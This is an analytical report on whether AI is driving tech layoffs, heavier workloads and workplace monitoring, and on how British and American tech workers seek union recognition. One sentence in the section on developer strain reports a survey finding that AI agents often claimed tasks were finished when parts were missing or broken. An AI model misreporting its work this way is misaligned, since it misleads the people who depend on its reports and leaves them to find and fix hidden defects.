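Tech companies already had other reasons to hire less when ChatGPT appeared. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, making it more expensive to fund growth. Many tech companies had hired heavily between 2020 and 2022. In 2022, a change to Section 174 of the US tax code stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development straight away. Remote work had also made it easier to move some jobs to cheaper countries.

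Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates to test whether rates could explain their results. The adjustment barely changed the gap in employment growth between young workers in the groups most and least exposed to AI, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of rates on office jobs. Timing is stronger evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

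They also tested for over-hiring. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose sharply relative to the least exposed jobs, but by November 2022 it was roughly back to its earlier relative level. A correction for over-hiring should have ended there, but employment fell by about another 17 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out technology firms or all computer occupations. They take this as evidence against the tax explanation too, because Section 174 would mainly affect companies that develop software.

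They tested offshoring only indirectly, by looking at jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which are also harder to move abroad. Young workers in the jobs more exposed to AI did worse in this group too, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Education made a bigger difference. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to about 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach.

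The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two estimates are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points, so the finding is probably more reliable for office jobs than for the economy as a whole.

The other studies cover these rival explanations in less detail. The Yale researchers rely mainly on timing. A shift that began before AI was widespread must have had another cause, but they can't identify that cause this way. Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, two groups that face much the same economy. They found some link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work, which is a reason not to dismiss offshoring.

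The test that excludes technology firms shows that the problem extends beyond the tech industry, which makes AI a more likely cause of the general pattern. But it provides little evidence about why tech companies themselves cut jobs. AI could be leading banks and insurers to hire fewer young people while over-hiring and interest rates explain most of the layoffs at Google and Meta.

### What AI can now do in software work

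Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. AI could hardly have taken over their work by then, and over-hiring is a far better explanation.

By 2026, AI could plausibly do a programmer's work. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work instead of writing code line by line.

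This does not mean that Anthropic could do without 90% of its engineers. Someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works, and 45 times as much code is not necessarily 45 times as useful. Anthropic's staff also know Claude unusually well, so other companies may gain less from it. If software becomes much cheaper to produce, customers may want more of it, and whether a company needs fewer programmers will depend on how much more they want.

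Still, Anthropic's figures make it more believable that a company laying people off in late 2026 did so because AI had replaced their work, or because it expected AI to. An executive who says that a smaller team can now do the same programming may well be right. To judge that, employees would need evidence from their own company, because a figure from an AI laboratory can't show what happened at a payments firm or a social network.

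### What would settle the question

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every employer, be updated often, and include each worker's age and occupation. Researchers would also need to know which companies had adopted AI, and for which tasks. The ADP records can't show this because they don't identify the firms. The Yale researchers have asked AI companies to release data on how people use their products, which would help fill the gap.

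Companies that adopt AI early differ from those that don't. They may be growing faster or under more pressure to cut costs, and either could affect hiring. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to find similar companies that adopted it at different times and check whether their employment diverged only after the earlier ones adopted it.

It would be easier to establish whether AI caused a single round of layoffs. The company could say which tasks the dismissed workers did and who or what does them now. AI replaced those workers if it now does their tasks, but not if remaining colleagues work longer hours to do them or new staff do them in another country. Budgets would show whether the savings went to data centres, and planning documents from before the announcement would show whether managers had decided on the cuts for other reasons. Employers hold nearly all of this information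 and have little reason to publish it.

Most of what Google's petitioners want, such as guaranteed severance pay, would help people whether or not AI caused the cuts, so organisers don't need to wait until the cause is known.

The cause matters more when a union decides what else to demand. Where AI has replaced people, retraining and transfers to other work would be useful. Where a company cut jobs because it expected AI to replace people, as Block mostly did, a right to be rehired would protect workers if managers turn out to be wrong. Rules on how the employer uses AI would do little for someone laid off to pay for a data centre or because the company overhired in 2021. If the main effect is that young people never get hired, making existing jobs safer would not help them. It could even make employers more cautious about hiring, unless the union also bargained for entry-level jobs.

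## Has AI made tech work heavier and more closely monitored?

Most people at Google and Meta have kept their jobs, and many of their complaints are about the work itself. Dan Freedman says Google expects more of him while making him use a tool he distrusts, and Meta's American staff objected to software that recorded their keystrokes. Employers point out that AI saves their staff time. Both could be right, because the time saved on one task may be filled with other work.

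### How a tool that saves time can add work

Suppose AI lets a programmer finish a feature in two days instead of four. If the manager now expects two features every four days, the programmer works as long as before but has twice as many features to test and maintain. The job may also grow because AI makes it easier to attempt work that someone else used to do. And if the company has laid off colleagues, the remaining workers take on some of their tasks, whether or not AI helps with them.

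The extra work is easiest to see in code review. When a programmer changes shared code, a colleague usually reads the change before it goes into the product. AI can write code much faster than a person can read it, and the programmer may submit it without reading it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one reviewer complained that people asked about their code now reply, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

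Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how work changed at a 200-person US technology company. Ye visited regularly for eight months, sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. They described their findings in Harvard Business Review in early 2026, and Ye discussed them with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school.

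AI did not free up the employees' time. They took on tasks that would once have gone to others, or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their days had fewer natural breaks. They also kept several jobs going at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings. Often nobody had asked them to do this. They described particular moments in terms of momentum, but looking back on the whole experience, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers come to expect the extra effort, which then pushes people to do still more.

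The study is good evidence of how AI can add work, but not of how often it does. It covers one company, with no comparison to a similar company that doesn't use AI, and Ye gave no figures for the hours people worked.

### Faster work and longer hours

Output per hour, hours worked and strain don't always change together. A developer might produce twice as much, go home at the usual time and still be exhausted.

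The best-known trial of AI coding tools measured only how long tasks took. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers. Neither result rules out a slowdown, as the confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers, and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers.

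METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

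Newer studies are much larger, but they aren't randomised. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Microsoft engineers who were using coding agents in early January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimated they would have without the agents, based on colleagues who didn't use them. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells such tools. They didn't measure hours, so the study can't show whether anyone worked longer.

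Some evidence on working time comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

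Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The researchers calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output, so most of it came from producing more in a day. But their data show when people submitted code, not how long they worked, so the researchers could have missed a longer working day.

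The burden fell mainly on reviewers. The company handled about three times as many pull requests with only half again as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Their review time didn't necessarily double. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI came to review 84%. The typical reviewer commented on as many pull requests as before and approved about twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that the lighter checking caused no sudden drop in quality.

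### What developers say about strain

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. They asked some of the developers how code review had changed since before AI-written code. Of the 322 who answered, 56% said reviewing code was more mentally draining, while 24% disagreed. Just over half said they had less patience and focus for reviews.

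In a survey of developers, 56% said keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Many also felt pressure to review faster. One blamed managers who "just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and leave no time for review. Most respondents used AI to help them review, and most of those who did thought it made them faster, but they found it no easier to keep up than developers who didn't use it. About 9% of those invited took part, and developers who were struggling may have been more likely to respond.

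Results were more positive at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including AI ones. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's anonymous survey of 412 employees. Among technical staff who used coding agents, 51% said the agents had reduced the mental load of their work and 31% said they had increased it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." In nine out of ten assessments of an agent, the user said it had saved time that week, but those who reported more time saved were hardly any more likely to report a lighter mental load.

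*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports even more favourable answers. In its survey of developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said tasks took less mental effort. But 41% said they often found that an agent had reported a job as finished when parts were missing or broken.

These surveys conflict less than they seem to, because Newman and colleagues asked about reviewing other people's code, while the more positive results concern people's own use of AI. An engineer can save time writing code and lose some of it checking a colleague's. At JetBrains, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. Team leads were more likely to deal with it. The TUC newsletter calls such material "workslop" and attributes some of it to managers who set blunt targets for using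 AI.

Two smaller studies give reason for caution about any overall verdict. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, questioned 44 software practitioners at nine organisations and found that AI had moved effort from producing work to checking it, but could not determine whether total effort had gone up or down. White (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read code with and without AI while responding to a physical signal, a standard way to measure mental effort. Their reactions were 11.2% slower with AI, but they did not rate the work as any harder. Experienced engineers may react differently, but the result suggests that people can misjudge how hard they are working when they use AI.

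The evidence of strain is fairly good for people who review a lot of code and mixed for developers in general, though feeling drained by code review is not the same as burnout. The evidence of longer hours is thin, because neither Newman and colleagues nor the JetBrains survey compared people's total hours with their hours before AI.

### Required use and usage counts

Some companies now require their staff to use AI. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, made it "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, He and colleagues write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, Shopify's teams must also show why AI could not do a job before they ask for more people. That rule could add to workloads, because a team that cannot show this must do the work with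 the staff it has.

Employers require AI use because they expect large productivity gains, and He and colleagues' findings partly support this. Output doubled at the company they studied, but it barely changed when the target was announced and rose only as each developer started using AI and gained experience with it. This suggests that having time to learn the tools matters more than being ordered to use them.

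Managers can also measure how much AI each person uses. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and a company's systems can record how many tokens each engineer uses and when. Agarwal and colleagues report that Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for AI spending. Executives at Nvidia and Meta have argued that a good engineer's token bill should be high compared with their pay. The reasoning is that heavy users are the most productive engineers.

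The researchers tested this idea on 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used at least 39 times as many tokens as light users. Some of the extra use may have been worthwhile, since commits don't capture planning or research, but a manager who ranks engineers by tokens is mostly measuring how much they like working with AI.

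Some employers have also decided that token use is a poor measure of work. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top token user, but it came down after press reports. Meta later told engineers that it would not use token counts to judge their impact. Amazon closed a similar leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure. Other targets can put similar pressure on staff. One developer told Newman and colleagues about having to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought such numbers might now count for more in performance reviews.

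### Proton's re-interviews

Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, went further than counting tokens. On 26 October 2026 it emailed staff to say that it would interview many of them again about how they used AI. The email called the interviews "consequential" and said the review they contributed to might affect "continued employment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Proton Re-Interviews Staff About AI Use* (2026). Each interviewer would come from outside the employee's team and have "strong AI capability".

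The email said Proton needed people who could turn AI into better products and new ways of working. After the news site 404 Media published the plan, Proton denied using AI as an excuse for layoffs. *Proton CEO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it was short of talent, was still hiring and wanted to find out who needed more support. That was hard to reconcile with an internal message in which its chief executive, Andy Yen, had written, "This will be the last year that we hire engineers". When an employee asked for a few days to test the security of new code, Yen called the idea "loser thinking".

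Yen cancelled the interviews on 30 October, a day after 404 Media published a longer investigation. According to *Proton’s CEO Cancels AI ‘Re-Interviews’* (Cox, 2026), he told staff that the interviews had already served their purpose by getting people to talk and learn about AI, and that no jobs would be cut because of AI in a coming reorganisation. But one employee said that many staff had raised concerns and Proton did nothing until the plan became public. The same employee said the company would now assess the same things in performance reviews, which would mean staff are still judged on how they use AI.

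### How common is monitoring?

The best-known British figures on workplace monitoring date from 2021. In a poll of 2,209 workers in England and Wales for the TUC, 60% reported surveillance and monitoring at work that year, up from 53% in 2020. BritainThinks ran the poll online in December 2021, according to the TUC's notes. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and many people had recently begun working from home, so today's AI tools can't explain the rise. The poll covered workers of all kinds, not just those in tech.

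More recently, the GMB, a British general union, found that 48% of workers believed their employer was using AI to monitor or track them, according to TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* (2026). Some of those workers may be wrong, but the suspicion can still make a job unpleasant, and workers have little way to check it if their employers don't explain what they collect.

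Workers across the EU report largely positive experiences of AI at work, but the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) also notes that technologies for monitoring and managing staff can increase stress. This fits the complaints at Meta, where many employees who build AI object to being recorded by it.

None of these surveys shows how many tech companies track their staff more closely because of AI. The strongest evidence comes from individual employers. It includes Meta's keystroke tracking, the token counts, and two internal AI tools at the New York Times that the paper's tech workers' union says track and evaluate employees. That union and another at the paper have taken legal action. These cases show that AI has made new kinds of monitoring possible and that large employers use them, but not that such monitoring is typical.

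### What the law already limits

British employers may monitor staff, but data protection law sets conditions. The employer needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate business interest that workers' rights don't outweigh. Consent rarely works, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The monitoring must also be necessary for a stated purpose, so employers should use a less intrusive method if it would achieve the same purpose. Staff are normally entitled to know what the employer collects and why.

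If monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the employer must assess its impact before starting. Keystroke logging would normally require this assessment. The employer should seek the views of staff or their representatives where appropriate, but doesn't need their agreement. The same law covers token counts linked to a named engineer, because these are also personal data.

*Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)* says some surveillance may fall under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It also warns of discrimination, reporting that 8% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers said employers tracked their exact location with handheld or wearable devices, compared with 4% of white workers. *Negotiating the future of work*, by the British think tank IPPR, argues that workers need a meaningful say over surveillance. Existing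 law gives them the right to information and the right to complain, but not the right to veto surveillance.

German workers can have something closer to a veto through a works council, a staff body separate from a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can negotiate over what a tool records and who sees the results before anyone switches it on. But staff have to elect a council first, and not every workplace has one.

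American workers have much less protection. Federal law restricts the interception of private communications, but its exceptions leave employers wide freedom to monitor work computers. Employers cannot legally spy on union organising. Some states add their own rules. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but the notice gives them no way to refuse it. California gives employees of larger companies the right to find out what personal data the company holds about them.

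### Separating AI from the layoffs

A company could test whether AI adds to workloads by giving it to randomly chosen teams first, without cutting staff or raising targets. It would need to record everyone's hours, the number of tasks and reviews they handled, and how drained they felt, before and after the AI was introduced. If the load rose only in the teams with AI, the tool would be the cause. Giving some of those teams a higher output target would show how much of the strain came from managers' expectations.

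Researchers would also need to look at teams that had layoffs but did not adopt AI. If workloads rose as much on those teams as on teams that had both, the layoffs would be the more likely cause.

In He and colleagues' study, the number of reviewers at the company grew by half, so a shrinking staff can't explain why each had twice as much to review. The extra code came mainly from developers who had started using AI, although they also had a target to double their output. Google, by contrast, has repeatedly cut jobs while pressing staff to use AI, and either could explain the heavier workload that Freedman describes.

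## Can tech workers win recognition?

Google's engineers can ask for a lighter workload whatever is making it heavier, but Google does not have to negotiate with a union it doesn't recognise. Some tech workers have won recognition. In October 2025, staff at the studio ZA/UM became the first British games workers to do so, according to IWGB Game Workers' *Rockstar Games workers launch bid for IWGB Union recognition*. If a company refuses, as Google did in May 2026, workers have to rely on the legal procedure.

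### The UK procedure

A union starts by writing to the employer to ask for recognition, giving its name and describing the bargaining unit. The procedure applies only to employers with at least 21 workers, so it leaves out many startups.

As in the DeepMind case, the employer has ten working days to reply to the union's letter. If it offers to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days for talks. The union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) if the employer refuses or ignores the letter, or if the talks fail.

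A CAC panel then decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the workers in the proposed unit must already belong to the union. The panel also checks that the employer doesn't recognise another union for any of those workers, and that no rival union has applied to represent them. If the panel rejects the application, the union can reapply once it meets these tests. But once the panel accepts an application, the union normally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group.

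Workers who fear for their jobs may worry that the membership check will identify them to their employer. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) shows how the check works. The transport union RMT wanted to represent technicians and engineers at Telent Technology Services, who maintain communications equipment for Transport for London. The company supplied a list of 61 workers and the union a list of 21 members. A CAC case manager compared the lists and reported that 34% of the workers were members. Neither side saw the other's list, so Telent learned how many of its workers had joined but not which ones.

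Once the panel accepts an application, the union and the employer have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides. RMT and Telent agreed on a narrower unit than RMT had proposed, so the panel had to check the membership again. On 30 July, almost 12 weeks after RMT applied, it confirmed that the application was still valid.

Deciding a contested bargaining unit can take much longer. The National Union of Journalists applied in November 2025 to represent Politico's editorial staff in London, and the panel did not decide on the unit until 27 April 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Bargaining Unit Decision* (2026).

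If more than half of the workers in the final unit are members, the union can ask the panel to grant recognition without a ballot. The panel can still order one if it thinks a vote would help industrial relations, or if a significant number of members say they don't want the union to bargain for them. Everyone in the unit can vote in a ballot, including non-members.

After the union wins recognition, it has 30 working days to agree with the employer on a method of bargaining, including who attends meetings and how often they take place. If they can't agree, the CAC can impose a legally binding method. This can force an employer to meet the union and follow a procedure, but not to agree to a pay rise.

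### What changed in April 2026

Until 6 April 2026, a union applying for recognition also had to show that most of the unit would probably support it. Organisers often collected petitions to show this. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement, as the CAC explains in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026).

The Act also removed the requirement that a union have the support of at least 40% of the whole unit to win a ballot. It now needs only a majority of the votes cast. Suppose 600 workers in a unit of 1,000 vote, 350 for recognition and 250 against. The union would have lost under the old rule, which required 400 votes for recognition, but it wins under the new one.

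The change makes no difference when more than 80% of the unit votes, because any majority of the votes is then also more than 40% of the unit. The old rule mattered when turnout was low, because each person who didn't vote made the 40% target harder to reach. An employer can fairly object that 350 people may now choose a union for 1,000. But the old rule in effect counted people who didn't vote as opposed to the union, even though they hadn't said so.

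The membership threshold has not yet fallen, and the panel in the Telent case still gave it as 10% at the end of July. The Act allows ministers to set it anywhere from 2% to 10%, according to *UK Employment Rights Act 2025*, a guide for employers from the law firm Covington (Rowlands, Bracebridge and colleagues, 2026).

At a threshold of 10%, UTAW could apply on behalf of all Meta's UK staff with the 500 sign-ups its London organiser mentioned. If everyone then voted, it would need just over 2,500 votes to win. At a threshold of 2%, it could apply with 100 members.

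Applying with so few members would be risky, because a union that lost normally could not apply again for three years. The old test of likely support was a burden, but it also stopped unions from entering ballots they were almost sure to lose. Organisers now have to judge for themselves whether they have enough support to win.

An employer could once block a union by signing an agreement for the same workers with a staff association that the employer controlled or influenced. Now, if the employer does this after receiving a union's request, the union can still apply within a 20-day window. The CAC also expected a rule to take effect later in 2026 that would fix the size of the unit on the day it receives the application. An employer could then no longer dilute the union's support by hiring more people during the case.

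### How often unions succeed at the CAC

The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) received 76 applications for recognition in the year to 31 March 2026, a fifth more than the year before, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). It accepted most of the applications it considered. It granted recognition without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots. Another 19 cases ended in a voluntary agreement.

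Unions therefore succeeded in about 35 cases, not including any ballots they won. Some of those cases began in the previous year, and some of the 76 applications were still open at the end, so these figures don't give a success rate. Still, they suggest that a union that reaches the CAC has a reasonable chance, and that it is more likely to succeed through majority membership or a settlement than through a vote. The CAC did not have to impose a bargaining method that year.

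These figures cover every industry, and the year ended six days before the new rules began. The old procedure required unions to show likely majority support, so those that applied tended to be strong already. Now that weaker unions can apply, more applications could succeed while the success rate falls.

The numbers are also small for a whole country. The CAC registered its 1,500th recognition application during the year, after 25 years in its present form, an average of about 60 a year. Many employers recognise unions without going through the procedure, but few workforces have used it to win recognition from an employer that refused throughout.

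### Access to the workplace and Prospect's agreements

The statutory right of access, which began on 30 October 2026, helps a union reach the membership it needs. Under the process Rowlands and colleagues describe, the union sends the employer a standard form. The employer has 15 working days to respond, and the two sides then have 25 working days to negotiate. If they don't agree, the union can ask the CAC to decide. An employer that responds and negotiates but never agrees can therefore keep a union out for about eight weeks before the CAC becomes involved.

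The right belongs to independent unions, those that no employer controls. They don't need to have members at the company already. The government proposed exempting employers with fewer than 21 workers, which would make no difference at Meta or Google. Union officials must give five working days' notice of their first visit and two days' notice of later ones. The employer has to provide a suitable room if it has one and may not record the meeting. The union can use its visits to recruit and support members, but not to organise a strike.

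If an employer breaches an access agreement, the CAC can fine it up to £75,000. The maximum rises to £150,000 for a second breach of the same agreement and £500,000 for a third. Even the largest fine would be trivial for Google, which might worry more about a public ruling against it.

From January 2027 employers must also give workers a written statement of their right to join a union. Rowlands and colleagues explain that new recruits must receive it by their first day. The government has proposed yearly reminders for everyone else, which an employer could probably post on its intranet. Software engineers who have never worked anywhere with a union may find the information useful, though an intranet notice is easy to ignore.

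This law played a large part in Prospect's agreements with Meta and Google. Google announced its agreement on the first working day after the right took effect. It told Kelly that it had acted "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve "direct dialogue" with staff. Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, called the agreement a sign that the union could negotiate with "even the biggest global tech companies". Google's explanation is more convincing, since a union could soon have asked the CAC to order access anyway.

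Meta signed in September, more than a month before it had to. It also agreed to tell its UK workers about their right to join a union, according to *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline* (Collins, 2026). Meta was more cooperative than Google, although it already knew the law was coming.

Neither agreement is recognition, because neither obliges the company to bargain. Stan reports that Prospect hopes to recruit enough Google staff to seek recognition later, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI. Prospect would need at least 700 members among Google's 7,000 or more UK employees to apply on behalf of them all.

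Competition between unions could complicate recognition. UTAW, Unite and Prospect have all tried to recruit Meta's British staff. If Meta voluntarily recognised Prospect for the whole UK workforce, UTAW could not use the statutory procedure to represent the same people. The new exception would not help, because Prospect is an independent union. Meta has given no sign of planning this, but the rules would let it choose the union it finds easier to deal with. The unions therefore have a good reason to cooperate, as the CWU and Unite have done in their joint application for DeepMind's staff.

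### Wikimedia: who belongs in the unit?

UTAW asked for recognition at the Wikimedia Foundation on 24 June 2026. The CWU's *Wikipedia Workers to Seek Union Recognition* (2026) called the request a "global first". The foundation hires its British staff through another company, Safeguard, which is their legal employer.

Safeguard offered to negotiate on 7 July, within the ten working days it had to respond. The first meeting, with an Acas mediator, took place on 31 July. UTAW applied to the CAC on 6 August, as the 20 working days for negotiation ran out, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Two weeks later, the union passed the membership check.

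The dispute is over who the union would represent. UTAW wants the unit to include all the foundation's UK staff. On 18 August Safeguard proposed leaving out managers, lawyers and some human resources staff, because their jobs could create a conflict of interest. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that the foundation's side also wanted to exclude people with access to confidential information.

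The employer's concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable. A human resources officer might see the company's pay offer before the union did, and a lawyer might advise on how to respond to the union's demands. Both would be helping the employer in negotiations over their own pay. The union answers that managers work under the same conditions as everyone else and should have a say in them. It also says Safeguard has misunderstood how the foundation sets those conditions. The conflict seems real for people who work on the negotiations, but it is much weaker for someone who manages two engineers and has no influence over pay.

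When a CAC panel decides on a unit, it mainly considers whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It also considers the workers' characteristics and location, and tries to avoid splitting a workforce into many small units. In the year to March 2026, panels had to decide on the unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

Each side blames the other for the delay. In October Safeguard told staff that the CWU preferred to end the voluntary talks. Wiki Workers United called this misleading and said that Safeguard had asked for only two meetings, both about narrowing the unit. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, almost five months after the request. The decision would settle only who belongs in the unit, although the union says it already has a large majority.

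Disputes like this could be common in tech, where many engineers have "lead" or "manager" in their job titles. Including hundreds of managers would raise the number of votes a union needs to win, which could change the result if its support is strongest among junior engineers. Wikimedia's case is unusual because the union is the side asking to include the managers.

### The vote at Rockstar

In November 2026, UK staff at Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted 1,163 to 381 against recognising the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), according to *Rockstar Union Vote Fails 3 to 1* (Aurum, 2026).

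UK employees below director level could vote whether or not they belonged to the union, and Kerr (2026) reports in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* that 93.2% of them did. That turnout implies an electorate of about 1,650, so roughly 70% of eligible staff voted no and 23% voted yes. At that turnout, the union would have lost under either the old statutory rule or the new one.

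Rockstar's management had already accepted the recognition deal that staff voted on. The union and the company had negotiated it for four months, according to Gamereactor's *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union* (2026). Killscreen's *Rockstar Workers to Vote on Union Recognition* (2026) says the deal would have given workers a say over pay and bonuses, overtime, redundancies, flexible working and policies on generative AI. On AI, the union would have had a right to be consulted, which is weaker than a right to negotiate. GeekRadar's *Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition on 93.2% turnout* (2026) points out that the vote was about how staff would deal with management and that the ballot contained no pay offer.

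Most of the reported objections were to the union and collective bargaining rather than to particular terms of the deal. The most widely reported objection was about bonuses. GTA 6 came out on 19 November, during the voting period, and staff expected large payments. Executives reportedly told them that recognition would legally prevent the company from negotiating pay with individuals. *Rockstar staff reject union recognition amid GTA 6 bonus concerns* (Tilo, 2026) reports that a union representative told Bloomberg many saw "a choice between union recognition and individual bonuses".

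The executives' warning was too simple. Aurum, citing the games site IGN, explains that Rockstar could still have offered individual bonuses or honoured earlier promises, although the union could have challenged offers that bypassed collective bargaining. An employee worried about a bonus might have voted no even after hearing a more accurate warning, since a legal challenge could at least have delayed the money.

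Some staff also distrusted the IWGB. An old union strategy document shared in its Slack channel described plans for "disruption" at Rockstar, though organisers said it was not their current strategy. Tilo reports that other employees felt the union had not properly answered their questions about what recognition would mean for their jobs, or how it would manage a unit of 1,600 people.

Others were content. Matthew Timewell, a production coordinator who has worked at Rockstar for more than 17 years, said he felt "respected, valued, and well-looked after". Ben Giacone, who manages translation projects, praised the union's work elsewhere but thought it didn't suit Rockstar, where he considered the pay and bonuses among the best in the industry. Rockstar is also one of the few large studios that have not been making mass layoffs, so the fear that drives organising at Meta and Google was weaker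 there.

It is hard to say how much management influenced the result. Before the vote, Rockstar's head of publishing, Jennifer Kolbe, said that if staff wanted a union, "they will have a union". But someone circulated anti-union pamphlets, and the company had dismissed 34 workers in October 2025, 31 of them British members of the IWGB. Rockstar says they leaked company secrets, while the union says the company dismissed them for organising. An employment tribunal in Glasgow has heard the case but not yet given judgment. The dismissals may have frightened some voters and angered others. Based on interviews, Aurum calls the bonuses the deciding factor, but nobody has published a survey of why people voted as they did.

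The union still exists despite the defeat, and its members can organise and have an official represent them individually, but Rockstar has no duty to bargain. *Rockstar Workers Vote Against Unionizing* (MacLeod, 2026) contrasts this with the US, where forming a union is closer to all or nothing. The IWGB said it had more work to do to win colleagues' trust. The three-year wait probably doesn't apply, because the vote was on a voluntary deal and apparently wasn't ordered by the CAC.

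Rockstar's result matters for the campaigns at Google and Meta because those companies also pay many engineers partly in bonuses and shares. Organisers there will need to explain early what would happen to individual awards. They could also overestimate their support if they judge it by the people who have already joined. At Rockstar, organisers had enough support to negotiate a full agreement, but three-quarters of voters rejected it.

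### The American route

Wikimedia's US staff began later than their British colleagues but finished first. They asked for voluntary recognition in the summer of 2026, after a large majority of eligible workers signed union cards, according to NABET-CWA's *Wikimedia Workers Demand Recognition of Their Union*. The foundation declined. It said staff had a "wide range of views on unionization", 404 Media's *Wikimedia waits until after its massive conference* reports.

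On 28 July the workers' union, the Communications Workers of America, asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to hold an election. The NLRB's *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc* (2026) records that the count on 3 September was 158 votes for the union and 14 against, out of 213 eligible voters. The Signpost reports that Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, had denied that the foundation had hired union-busting lawyers. He later said he had not known that it had hired Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers, and called the decision a mistake.

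The two countries' procedures differ in several ways:

| | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed to apply | 10% of the unit are union members | 30% of the unit sign cards or a petition |
| Votes needed to win | A majority of votes cast | A majority of votes cast |
| Recognition without a vote | Possible if most of the unit are members | Usually only if the employer agrees |
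| Managers | The CAC decides case by case | The law excludes supervisors |
| Wait after losing | Normally three years | At least one year |

American unions rarely apply with only 30% of workers signed up. They usually wait until well over half have signed, because they expect to lose some supporters once the employer starts campaigning.

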